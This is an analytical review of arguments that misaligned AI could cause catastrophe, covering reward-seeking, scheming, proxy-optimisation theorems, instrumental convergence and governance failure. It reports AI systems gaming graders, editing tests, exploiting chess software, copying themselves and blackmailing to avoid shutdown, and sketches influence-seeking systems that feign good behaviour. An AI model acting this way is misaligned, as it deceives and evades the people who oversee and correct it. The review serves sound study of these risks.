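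This depends on assumptions that *Physics of RL* itself calls unrealistic. They are that reasoning about reward helps at first, that it transfers between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do, and that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't improve attempts that involve such reasoning. One reader objected that reward-seeking might depend on the ordinary skills, so there would be little point in learning it separately. The reader also pointed out that arithmetic transfers to many tasks too, and it has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should favour whatever is broadly useful, much of which is ordinary competence.

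In December 2026 van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published a more general framework, which Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls trait selection decomposition. It quantifies the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, so that researchers can measure which pressure is responsible and act on it. The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. The researchers checked the framework on real language models and several training methods, so the evidence for it is stronger than for its toy predecessor.

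A model could also pursue reward only as a means to some long-term goal of its own, which researchers call scheming. That strategy would work across tasks too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that scheming may be less likely than plain reward-seeking, because a schemer must also keep checking whether reward still serves its goal. Training never uses the mechanism that would make the model stop pursuing reward, so that mechanism might gradually disappear or never form.

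If the prediction about variety is right, the standard remedy for misgeneralisation has a drawback. Varied tasks remove narrow shortcuts such as running right, but they also increase the advantage of rules that work everywhere. Adding more graded tasks cannot separate the goal of doing the job well from the goal of satisfying the grader if both always lead to the same answer. The experiment with Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b fits the prediction only partly. After training on varied tasks, the models sought reward more often, but mostly on coding tasks or where the scoring was obvious. In unfamiliar settings they often tried one exploit and then stopped. Nearly all of the training tasks involved software, so they may not have been varied enough to test the prediction.

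## From unexpected behaviour to catastrophe: the argument and its critics

Cheating on a coding test is a long way from catastrophe. The argument that connects the two has five premises:

1. Nobody can fully specify what people want as a training objective.
2. Training does not deliver exactly the objective that developers specify.
3. Strong optimisation widens the gap between what people want and what the system does.
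4. Capable agents can bring about extreme outcomes.
5. Most extreme outcomes are bad for people.

If all five hold, developers who keep optimising capable agents on imperfect objectives risk a catastrophe that nobody intended. The first two are the easiest to defend, but they show only that some gap exists. Most of the dispute is about whether the gap grows and how much harm it could do.

### Premise 1: nobody can fully specify the goal

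A training objective has to be an explicit mathematical function. Maier and colleagues point out that human preferences are vague, depend on context and don't settle unusual cases, so no function is likely to capture them completely. People also disagree about what truthfulness or ethical behaviour requires. Experiments suggest that even one person's choices are too inconsistent to fit a single utility function, which would assign every outcome a number such that the person always chose the outcome with the higher number.

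The traditional illustration is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. But *alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that computers can now grasp both what people's words mean and what they actually prefer, which they could not do ten years ago. This is a good point about comprehension, since any current chatbot could explain what was wrong with Midas's wish, but the premise is about what training rewards. In the Broken Promises test, o3's late checkpoint understood the rule and broke its promise anyway. Having one model judge another's answers may give developers a better proxy than a simple formula, but this is still a proxy.

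People often hand over work with incomplete instructions, though, and it usually goes well, so what matters is how much a designer must specify for the result to be safe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derive a lower limit on that amount. They study consequentialist objectives, which score only the outcome, not the actions that led to it. With such an objective, a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Training a model to imitate human actions, by contrast, scores the actions directly.

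In their model, the designer gives the agent a proxy for the true value of each outcome. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and an outcome is the full record of what follows, including every request, all incoming data and the logs from testing and use.

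For the average true value to reach a safety threshold t, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the designer's preferences:

bits = (1/p) × [t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))]

The best possible value is 1. The reference value q is roughly what a capable agent would achieve by pursuing a goal chosen without knowledge of the designer's preferences. (More exactly, it is the average for the best such goal, plus half a standard deviation.) The attainability p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the outcome where this chance is highest.

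Suppose p is one in a million, t is 0.5 and q is 0.01. The first term in the brackets is 0.5 × log₂ 50, or 2.82, and the second is 0.5 × log₂ 0.505, or −0.49. They add up to 2.33, and dividing by p gives about 2.3 million bits.

The bracket grows with the amount of information needed to pick out a safe outcome, which is small here. Most of the total comes from attainability, which the table shows matters far more than the reference value. The agent may be unable to reach a particular safe outcome, so the designer has to supply alternatives. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent can expect to go through about a million before it finds one it can reach.

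| Attainability | Bits needed if q = 0.01 | Bits needed if q = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 | 5,600 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.3 million | 5.6 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2.3 billion | 5.6 billion |

A file of 2.3 million bits takes up only about 290 kilobytes, but all of it has to be information about the designer's preferences. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so a designer relying on comparisons alone would need at least 2.3 million of them, 23 times as many as Gao and colleagues used. However, information from any source counts towards the theorem's requirement, and the text used in pretraining must contain a great deal about what people want. The figure of 2.3 million bits only illustrates the formula, and Marklund and colleagues expect the true requirement to be much larger. They suggest that describing one outcome for the grid agent might take terabytes,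 and that a sufficient list might run to millions or billions of outcomes, but these are guesses.

The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome provides no information about the value of any other. This is false of human preferences, since anyone who knows that a blackout on Monday is bad can infer that a blackout on Tuesday would be too. The theorem further assumes that the outcomes an agent can reach are unrelated to the outcomes people value, but electricity companies, for example, have spent decades making good outcomes easy to reach.

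Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Every outcome in a group has the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. Attainability in the formula is then the chance that the agent can reach the group at all. They argue that this chance is about as small as the chance of reaching a single outcome, because similar outcomes should be similarly attainable. They analyse the extreme case, in which the agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none.

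The conclusion depends heavily on that step. Suppose instead that a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then 63 percent, and the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7. Real cases presumably lie in between. But an outcome here is a complete record of the future, so a single mistyped request produces a different outcome, and an agent that cannot reach one outcome may well be able to reach a nearly identical one. The theorem for groups therefore does not show that a safe objective needs a prohibitive amount of information.

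Both theorems also assume that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. Companies, by contrast, watch what a system does, collect complaints and retrain it. Marklund and colleagues agree that updating the objective should work better, because the designer can give feedback along the way, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what people want. They leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Updating probably works best when people can see failures and undo them, so it offers less protection against an irreversible first mistake or an agent that hides what it has done.

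### Premise 2: training does not deliver the goal exactly

Suppose that developers could write down exactly what they wanted. Many people assume that training would then produce a model that satisfies the objective, which Maier and colleagues call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. They reject it using a standard result from learning theory, which splits a model's shortfall from the ideal into three parts:

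shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because a finite network cannot represent every function. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of the situations the model will meet. Optimisation error arises because training stops before finding the best settings. None of the three can be negative, so the shortfall is zero only if all three are zero, and in practice none is.

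Maier and colleagues consider estimation error the most serious, because it changes the objective itself. A model that learns to recognise insects from photographs may rely on the leaves behind them and fail when an insect appears on an unusual background. Deployment can also make the data out of date. A recommendation system changes what its users watch, so the data it learned from no longer describe them.

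The premise is true but weaker than it sounds. It holds even if the model falls short of the ideal by only a thousandth, and the formula does not indicate how the model's behaviour will differ from the ideal. Optimisation error can even be useful. Maier and colleagues list early stopping as one of its sources, then recommend it as a safeguard. They are right to do so, because a model that only partly optimises a flawed objective may be safer than one that maximises it.

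The best-known case for optimism is a 2023 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. Byrnes (2023) quotes their argument at length in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Belrose and Pope argue that developers can read and change every number in a network, control all its input, and repeat an experiment as often as they like after resetting the network's memory. Parents have no such powers over their children, most of whom still grow up reasonably considerate. Belrose and Pope also argue that training would tend to remove a secret plan to kill people, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers, could improve the network's performance by using the plan's circuitry for something else.

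One reply is that having access to a network's numbers is very different from understanding what is going on inside it. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* describes a huge gap between the two and argues that research into understanding networks is slow. Byrnes notes that if a plane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can probably find out why fairly quickly, whereas a satisfying explanation of why a language model wrote "apple" and not "banana" might take decades. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* questions the value of experiments. It argues that a sufficiently capable system would not mistake a simulation for a real chance to take over, and that methods that shape the behaviour of weaker systems may not work on stronger ones.

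Byrnes challenges the claim about gradient descent by observing that a person can have a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it. This is not very persuasive, because brains do not appear to learn by gradient descent, and Byrnes suspects that their cruder way of learning explains the difference. The training runs described earlier provide better evidence. Gradient descent may well remove circuitry that does not help the score, but acting on beliefs about the grader can raise the score, and this behaviour became more common as o3's training went on. Belrose and Pope's argument is therefore more convincing for plots that bring no reward during training than for habits that do.

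Byrnes accepts that many of their points would be plausible if the most powerful future systems learn much as current language models do, though he also finds some pessimistic accounts plausible. His main technical objection is that other kinds of system might keep learning as they work, so the results of an experiment on one would go out of date as soon as the system learned something new.

Steinhardt gives a different reason to doubt that developers can steer a network reliably, which is that networks resemble complex adaptive systems such as markets, ecosystems and brains. These systems have many interacting parts that adapt to their surroundings and to each other, and attempts to control them often backfire. For example, a highway built to relieve congestion can attract so many new drivers that congestion gets worse. Such systems can also have goals that none of their parts has. An ant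 colony defends its nest although each ant follows simple rules, and organisations tend to preserve themselves and grow whatever their official purpose.

Standard engineering methods work less well on systems like these. Engineers build machines from separate modules so that they can test and repair each one, but the parts of a network are too entangled for that. Engineers also add backups to make a machine reliable, but networks often learn several copies of the same function, which makes them harder to analyse. Steinhardt also compared training to treatment with antibiotics, where a low dose allows resistant bacteria to survive. If developers start with weak supervision and strengthen it gradually, the model may learn to deceive a little better at each stage. Strong supervision from the start might prevent it from learning to deceive at all.

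One objection is that artificial neurons, unlike drivers and bacteria, do not pursue ends of their own. Steinhardt answered that something like an agent could form at a level between the neuron and the whole network, much as part of the brain of a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder maintains a compulsion and produces reasons for giving in to it. Even if no such agent forms, the users and companies around a model adapt to it.

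Other critics find the argument partly circular, because people tend to call a system complex when they find it hard to understand, and such systems are naturally hard to control. They also object that the examples mostly describe a single intervention, whereas people who really want to control something keep adjusting their approach. One critic added that GPT-4 had written several of the examples on request, which suggested that GPT-4 itself was fairly easy to control.

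Anthropic's experiments with cheating give some support to both sides. The strict ban on cheating backfired in just the way Steinhardt had in mind, but permission to cheat improved the model's behaviour elsewhere. The analogy gives good reason to expect side effects when developers intervene in training, but it is a poor guide to how serious they will be. Steinhardt acknowledged that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet common in networks.

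### Premise 3: strong optimisation widens the gap

Some imperfect proxies are safe under any amount of pressure. Suppose that a proxy is within e of the true value for every possible outcome. The outcome with the highest proxy score then has a true value that is at most 2e below the best available:

true(chosen) ≥ proxy(chosen) − e ≥ proxy(best) − e ≥ true(best) − 2e

If a proxy's error is at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, even optimising it perfectly gives an outcome at most 0.02 worse than the best possible one. A catastrophe therefore requires a proxy that is badly wrong about some outcomes, and optimisation that leads to them.

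Optimising a proxy may lead to catastrophe even if the proxy is wrong about very few outcomes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction where two trains are arriving. People value the four settings at 0.9 if both trains go straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 if one of them turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. A proxy that agrees about the first three but gives the crash a score of 1 is wrong about only one setting, yet an agent that optimises it will crash the trains. With 20 switches there would be 1,048,576 settings, so a proxy could be right about more than 99.9999 percent of them and still rank a crash first.

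Cross and colleagues prove that this can happen in any finite world where people prefer some states to others but regard none as perfect. If the proxy is allowed to be wrong about even one state, some proxy that meets this condition will lead a strong enough optimiser to the worst state. In a continuous world, a proxy with a thin spike at the worst state can pass any test that only requires it to be nearly right almost everywhere, so such a test does not rule out this outcome.

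A proxy can fail even if it includes everything people care about. In 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found conditions under which any proxy that leaves out one valued attribute leads to catastrophe. The philosopher Sven Neth later objected that a proxy might include every attribute and merely simplify how they combine. Cross and colleagues show how such a proxy can fail, using the example of a restaurant agent whose proxy includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the proxy trades one off against the other at the wrong rate, the agent may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

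These proofs show that dangerous proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that they have not shown how likely training is to produce one. They built the spike on purpose, and they expect that more natural proxies will be well aligned if they pass a strict test. Estimating the probability of catastrophe would require a theory of which functions training tends to produce. Networks seem to favour simple functions, but simplicity can be defined in many ways, and the choice of definition can make a given function seem almost certain or almost impossible.

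Maier and colleagues argue that continued optimisation will plausibly lead to the strong regime of Goodhart's law, where the true score falls, because the proxy leaves so many dimensions of human preferences unconstrained. They also argue that nobody can measure the relevant distributions, since the true goal cannot be written down. But if so, nobody can know that the strong regime is the default. The evidence from two open reward models, whose scores had roughly normal tails, gives their argument little support. The measured curves for language models, which do rise and fall, are better evidence for the premise, although the falls happened in experiments where the worst result was a bad answer.

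A separate objection is that a system need not pursue the score its developers optimised. OpenAI heavily optimised GPT-3 to reduce its prediction error, yet GPT-3 does not act to reduce it. If someone asked it to choose its own training texts, it would not automatically pick the most predictable ones. Similarly, the human visual system learns to predict what it will see, but people do not spend their days in dark rooms, where prediction would be easiest.

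This is a strong reply to anyone who infers from training alone that a model will try to maximise its score. It works less well for agents trained with reinforcement learning, some of which do act on beliefs about their graders. But the theorems describe an agent that would do anything for a higher score, and an agent that cheats on graded tasks is far from that. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this. Developers usually stop training early and release a model with fixed weights. Such a model is not explicitly optimising anything, and whether it might behave as if it were is one of the questions they leave for future work.

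### Premise 4: capable agents can reach extreme outcomes

Marklund and colleagues argue that agents with outcome-based objectives are dangerous because they are competent, whereas in ordinary engineering danger often goes with poor performance. A humanoid robot controlled by a network with random weights will probably fall over and lie there, doing no good and little harm. But a superintelligent robot with a random goal, such as getting a high score from an untrained network that rates camera images, might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable to produce the images that score best.

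Their electricity grid example is more realistic. If the coding agent does nothing, the company keeps the service it already has. Random changes to the software are unlikely to cause a disaster, because it takes some skill to write a change that the company would accept. But suppose the agent is extremely capable and is rewarded for having fewer outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and edits the simulator so that the software still passes. Both measures look good while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

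The company could rule out either trick after discovering it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many other tricks to list in advance. Although the example is hypothetical, agents have already edited tests to pass them.

Whether an incompetent system is safe depends on its environment. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, acknowledge that in some environments random actions could change a great deal and do serious damage. The clumsy coding agent is harmless mainly because somebody reviews its changes. If it could send commands directly to the power grid, it might not need much skill to cause a blackout.

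Capability also comes in degrees, and an intermediate level can be better than either extreme. Marklund and colleagues start from the best policies available to an agent with no information about its environment or the designer's preferences. They use the proxy to shift probability among these policies, with a KL penalty that limits the change. They prove that, however little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure do better on average than the starting point. The main condition is that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others.

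They call this result Goldilocks' Law. It fits the example of the three answers, where moderate pressure helped before strong pressure did harm. But the theorem does not show how large the benefit would be or how to find the right amount of pressure. It also guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, so the proxy a developer actually uses may not help.

Maier and colleagues go further and argue that strong optimisation leads to a loss of human control. They rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. An agent can usually achieve more if it keeps running, keeps its current goal and gains resources and abilities. People who might switch it off or retrain it are obstacles, so optimisation would favour agents that resist them. Developers could try to train this resistance away, but they would face the problems in the first two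 premises again, because they would have to specify the unwanted behaviour completely and then rely on training to remove it.

As evidence, Maier and colleagues cite experiments in which models tried to copy themselves elsewhere, or used blackmail to avoid a shutdown. In another, researchers told o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to beat a chess engine. The models often exploited flaws in the game's software after concluding that they could not win with legal moves. These results show that current models can find such strategies, but controlled tests are weak evidence of how often the same behaviour would occur elsewhere.

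Maier and colleagues name Thorstad (2024) and Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) among those who doubt that instrumental convergence is inevitable. A strategy that is useful for many goals may still not be worthwhile for a particular agent. An agent with an hour to fix a bug, for example, gains little from acquiring resources. Training will also reinforce resistance to oversight only if the model sometimes resists and scores better as a result. Even Anthropic's Hacker-Opus refused to escape onto the internet unless researchers made a grader conspicuous. This is some evidence against a general drive to escape, although it also suggests that a badly designed grader could elicit the behaviour.

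This strengthens Maier and colleagues' case for a fixed limit on optimisation, since nobody can tell in advance when a system will become too capable to contain, and a loss of control might be irreversible. Developers could set the limit by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity. But the same ignorance makes it hard to know where the limit should be, so the argument supports caution without establishing a particular limit. Developers who set it too high would be falsely reassured, while setting it too low would give up benefits for no gain in safety.

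A limit would also have to apply to everyone who could build a dangerous system. Byrnes remains pessimistic even if controlling AI turns out to be technically easy, because some people would still build agents that single-mindedly pursue a goal. They might do so to make money, win a war or just see what happens.

### Premise 5: most extreme outcomes are bad

People have spent thousands of years arranging the world to suit themselves. Most ways of rearranging it would undo that work, so an agent that changes a great deal without regard to human preferences will probably make things much worse. This is the intuition behind the last premise, but making it precise has proved difficult.

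In March 2026, Marklund and colleagues defined catastrophe partly by what a capable agent would achieve by pursuing an unrelated goal. In their later paper on catastrophic performance, they call the definition in an early version of the March paper problematic because it relies on non-obvious facts about the environment. If such an agent did little harm, the definition would no longer describe a catastrophe. Their new definition avoids this by using two reference values that do not depend on what any agent would do.

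The baseline value is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent and people carried on as before. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events that has no connection with human preferences. To make this exact, Marklund and colleagues use the probability distribution over events that the shortest computer program can describe. An agent's performance V is then catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

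V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

At η = 1, the agent has eliminated the entire advantage that the existing world and its expected future have over a world unrelated to human wishes. A robot that knocks over a vase also leaves the world below the baseline, but only by a tiny fraction of that amount.

They calculate both values for a simple world, a grid of 48 by 48 squares with one place that people want to reach and another that they want to avoid. People have already got close to the good place and tend to move closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, with 4.1 from where they are now and 3.7 from the progress they can expect to make. The orthogonal value is 0, because a position chosen without regard to their preferences is as likely to be near the bad place as the good one. An agent that reduced the value to 3.9, halfway between the two values, would be catastrophic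 to degree 0.5.

A poor position on a grid is not a catastrophe, so the argument also uses an example from Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. Suppose a player has spent a long time building a city in a world of a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 kinds of block. A program that fills the cells at random takes only 12 symbols of Python code, not counting the parts that every such program shares. The result would almost certainly contain no buildings or parks. Other programs that short could hardly describe a city either, so under the simplest distribution the player would lose everything they have built.

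It would still be far from the worst case, which for a player with a phobia of spiders might be a city in which every building looks like a giant spider. A 12-symbol program could not describe that city either. The distinction matters because people usually worry about AI systems that are indifferent to them, and an indifferent system has no reason to seek out what people hate most. Cross and colleagues use a more extreme standard, under which a fully catastrophic proxy leads to the worst possible state.

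The definition clarifies what a catastrophe would be, but it does not show that a misaligned system would cause one. The argument about Minecraft is informal, and one could in principle invent a programming language in which the ideal city had the shortest description. More importantly, the goals that developers give AI systems are related to human preferences. Developers train models on human writing and judgements, so even a flawed proxy usually has much in common with what people want. The intuition about rearranging the world is strongest for an arbitrary goal. For a goal that is close but wrong, the theorems show that a catastrophe is possible, but not how likely it is.

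Philosophers also disagree about whether powerful AI would lead to destructive conflict. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend several reasons to doubt that people will manage to align such systems, including that the systems will form goals that conflict with human goals. Svarc objects that they have not substantiated the claim that extremely powerful AI would engage in destructive conflict with humanity. This is a real gap in the argument, because people and companies with conflicting goals often bargain or leave each other alone. Whether an AI system would do the same depends on what it could gain by fighting and on how well people could defend themselves.

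## Technical failure and governance failure

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is mainly about what AI systems might do. But people decide whether to train them, release them and keep using them. Harm may come from a fault in the system, from those decisions, or from both.

### Two definitions and four combinations

As a working definition, a technical failure occurs when a system does not do what its developers intended, whether or not they wrote those intentions down. This follows established usage in safety engineering. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a failure mode in that field is the specific way a system departs from its intended function.

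A governance failure occurs when people or institutions could have prevented or limited a harm but did not, or when nobody had the duty and power to do so. This is also a working definition, but a less standard one. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2022) uses "AI governance" for the norms and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, and for policy and research efforts to make that process go well. This includes company rules as well as laws, but does not specify when governance has failed. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026) uses the narrower term "accountability failure" for incidents that nobody can trace to a responsible unit, a contractual owner or an audit trail. Under the working definition, governance can also fail when the responsible person is known but does nothing.

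A harm can involve either kind of failure, both or neither, as four invented cases from one hospital show.

**Technical failure only.** The hospital uses a program to find tumours in chest scans. It did well in trials, and doctors check a sample of its results every week. A new drug then changes how lung tissue looks on a scan in a way nobody had reported, and the program starts missing tumours. The weekly check reveals the problem and the hospital switches the program off, but by then four patients have been diagnosed late.

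**Governance can fail without a technical failure.** Another program accurately predicts how long patients will stay in hospital, so that managers can plan bed use. The managers start using it to turn away people who would stay a long time. The program works as its developers intended, but the hospital's board never asks how the managers are using it.

Technical and governance failures can occur together. For example, a tumour-detection program has a technical failure: it misses tumours in images from one old scanner. Radiologists report this for three months, but the failure becomes one of governance too when managers keep the program running because it has shortened the waiting list.

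A bad outcome can occur without a technical failure or a governance failure. For example, a dispatch program sends the only free ambulance to a man with chest pain. A minute later, a woman across town has a stroke, and she waits 25 minutes for an ambulance. The program followed a sensible rule, and the health authority had paid for as many ambulances as it reasonably could.

### A test for governance failure

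Almost any harm looks preventable in hindsight, so a fairer test is whether a competent decision-maker with the authority to stop or limit the use would have done so, given what people knew or could easily have found out at the time. That person would have had no reason to withdraw the tumour program before the new drug arrived, but would have withdrawn it after the radiologists' reports.

Whether a check is worth its cost depends on how much harm a fault could cause. Suppose a check costs £20,000 and has a 1 percent chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise cause £10 million of harm. On average it prevents £100,000 of harm, so it is well worth the money. The same check would be a waste of money on a program that plans the canteen menu, where a fault would do far less harm.

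Sometimes nobody has the authority to stop a harmful use. In that case, the test is whether a competent person with that authority would have stepped in. If so, the governance failure is that nobody had the authority.

The test must also cover kinds of failure, because the details are often impossible to predict. Nobody at OpenAI foresaw in 2016 that its boat-racing program would circle in a lagoon. But developers now know that reinforcement learning tends to produce systems that raise their score without doing the intended task, so the novelty of a particular trick doesn't excuse a failure to monitor for such behaviour. As knowledge accumulates, failures that were once only technical also become failures of governance.

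Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that language models that resort to blackmail in tests are reproducing patterns of coercion common in human writing, so the behaviour should not surprise anyone. They conclude that alignment failure is "structural, not accidental" and that governance must look beyond the individual model. But blackmail that the developers did not intend is still a technical failure, whatever its origin. If it is as predictable as Sornette and colleagues believe, releasing the model without safeguards would also be a governance failure.

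### Does every technical failure come down to a decision?

A sceptic could reply that a system harms nobody until somebody decides to run it, so every harmful technical failure is also a governance failure and there is no real distinction between the two.

The premise is close to true, but a reasonable decision can still turn out badly, as it did for the hospital that checked its program every week and switched it off promptly. If that hospital received the same label as the one that ignored its radiologists for three months, the label would no longer show which of them needed to change how it makes decisions.

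The sceptic has a stronger case against the common division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader takes the author to mean that a catastrophe might well result from negligence, which would fall between the two categories. Rohin Shah replies that "accident" can still imply blame, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Treating technical and governance failure as separate questions avoids this dispute, because the negligent release of a faulty system is both.

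Real cases are harder to classify than invented ones. Jiao and colleagues studied 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children and assigned each one a primary failure mode. Harm occurred most often alongside misuse, governance failures and problems with the setting where people used the system, rather than defects in the model. But when two researchers independently classified a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement on failure modes was only 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By convention, that is barely enough for tentative conclusions. Assigning one primary mode per incident also hides combinations of failures. For example, Jiao and colleagues classified a false alarm from a school's weapons detector as a reliability failure, although they attributed its severity to the school's procedures.

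Another study, *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), examined 480 public incidents and found that in more than 93 percent the organisation had lacked basic measures such as monitoring and a response plan. This does not establish that the missing measures caused the incidents, because organisations without incidents may lack them just as often. The study also relied on automated classification and on public cases, which probably leave out many that organisations caught and fixed themselves. Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, calls the general difficulty the denominator problem, since hardly anyone counts the occasions when an AI system could have caused harm and didn't.

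### When no single decision is to blame

Competition poses a more serious problem, because it can lead to harm even when each participant behaves reasonably. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this is overlooked when risks are divided into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where systems cause harm by behaving in unintended ways. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and so on a person who might have prevented it by acting differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a structural perspective, which looks at how technology and people's incentives shape each other. They suggest that, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

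Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent but disputed interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains worked and nobody misused them. AI might have a similar effect if it helped countries find each other's hidden nuclear missiles. A government that feared losing its missiles would be under pressure to strike first, even if it wanted only to defend itself and no AI system took part in the fighting.

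A simple example shows how competition can have this effect. Two companies are each deciding whether to test a product for another three months. If both test, each earns £5 million. If only one tests, it earns £1 million and its rival earns £7 million. If neither tests, accidents reduce their earnings to £3 million each. Skipping the tests earns a company £2 million more whatever its rival does, so both skip them. Each then earns £2 million less than if both had tested, and the accidents also harm their customers.

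Neither company could have solved this alone, but a regulator with authority over both could have required the tests. This case counts as a governance failure because the definition includes harms that nobody had the duty and power to prevent. There may be nobody obvious to blame, but the lack of a regulator is still a gap that can be identified and filled. If one of the companies lobbied against creating the regulator, it may bear some of the blame.

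The lack of an authority that could have prevented a harm isn't always a governance failure, since an imaginary world government could prevent almost anything. It is fairer to ask whether people could realistically have created that authority. They often can within a country, but it is much harder between countries, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as a case where governments managed it. Competition doesn't always weaken safety, either, because car buyers will often pay for a safer car. It weakens safety most when the danger falls on other people or buyers cannot see it.

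Similar problems arise inside a single organisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that choices which seem reasonable in each department can combine to undermine safety, even if no employee is malicious and no AI is misaligned. Dividing responsibility can make an organisation safer if each person knows their role and has the power to intervene, but it becomes dangerous when an important activity is not part of anyone's role.

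### Losing control without noticing

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes how a whole society could lose control in this way. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A police force can learn by experiment how to reduce reported crime, but learning how to prevent crime is harder, because reports may fall only because victims have stopped making them. Machine learning can try far more strategies than people can, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between measurable goals and real ones. Companies would increasingly profit by manipulating customers, and police forces would hide their failures and create a false sense of security.

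At first, people would notice these problems and improve the measures. Eventually the task would become too complicated for them, and they would hand it over to systems that were also trained on something easy to measure. Countries that slowed down would fall behind. People would get richer for a while, so a majority might never agree that things had gone wrong.

The test of a competent decision-maker is hard to apply to this scenario because it depends on what people could easily find out. In the later stages, the systems have learned to improve the same crime figures and satisfaction surveys that a minister would consult, so even a competent minister might see no reason to act. The governance failure would have come earlier, when people could still have compared the figures with reality and protected an independent source of information.

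The second part of Christiano's essay is about systems that seek influence and, like a scheming model, do well in training to gain it. Choosing systems that seem well behaved would not help much if seeming well behaved were also a good way to gain influence. Society might come to depend on many such systems. A war or a serious cyberattack could then cause some of them to fail, which would disrupt others, until the damage was beyond repair. This would be a governance failure as well as a technical one, because people would have let themselves become so dependent on these systems.

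Several readers doubted the essay's account of gradual failure. Donald Hobson, commenting on it, imagined traffic lights that kept cars driving in circles so that the cars would not count as stuck in a jam. He argued that systems learning by trial and error would cause several public outcries before they found a way to cheat unnoticed, and that people would correct them each time. Carl Shulman thought that people with reasonably well-aligned AI would quickly use it to fix the remaining problems, whereas people who had lost the ability to fix them would soon lose control. Christiano himself expected people to solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe. His essay is most useful for explaining how governance could fail without an obvious disaster to prompt a response, but it offers little evidence of how likely that is.

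### Lessons from other accidents

People studied how organisations fail long before they used deep learning, and much of what they learned may apply to it. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, supports this. Supplying historical examples unrelated to AI raised accuracy from 75 to 83 percent when identifying how governance had failed.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary for health workers, defines the two properties on which the theory depends. A system is complex if no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. It is tightly coupled if a process, once started, has to finish within a certain time, which leaves little chance to step in. In a system with both properties, small faults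 can interact in unexpected ways and spread before anyone understands them.

In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) reserves the term "normal accident" for cases where everyone tries very hard to be safe and the system fails anyway. He excludes the Fukushima nuclear disaster because the plant's owner later admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. His distinction is close to the one between a purely technical failure and one that also involves governance. But even a normal accident may follow from an earlier governance failure. If people know that a design makes catastrophic accidents inevitable, the decision to build it has to pass the test, however careful the operators are. Perrow thought that some systems, including existing nuclear plants, should be abandoned.

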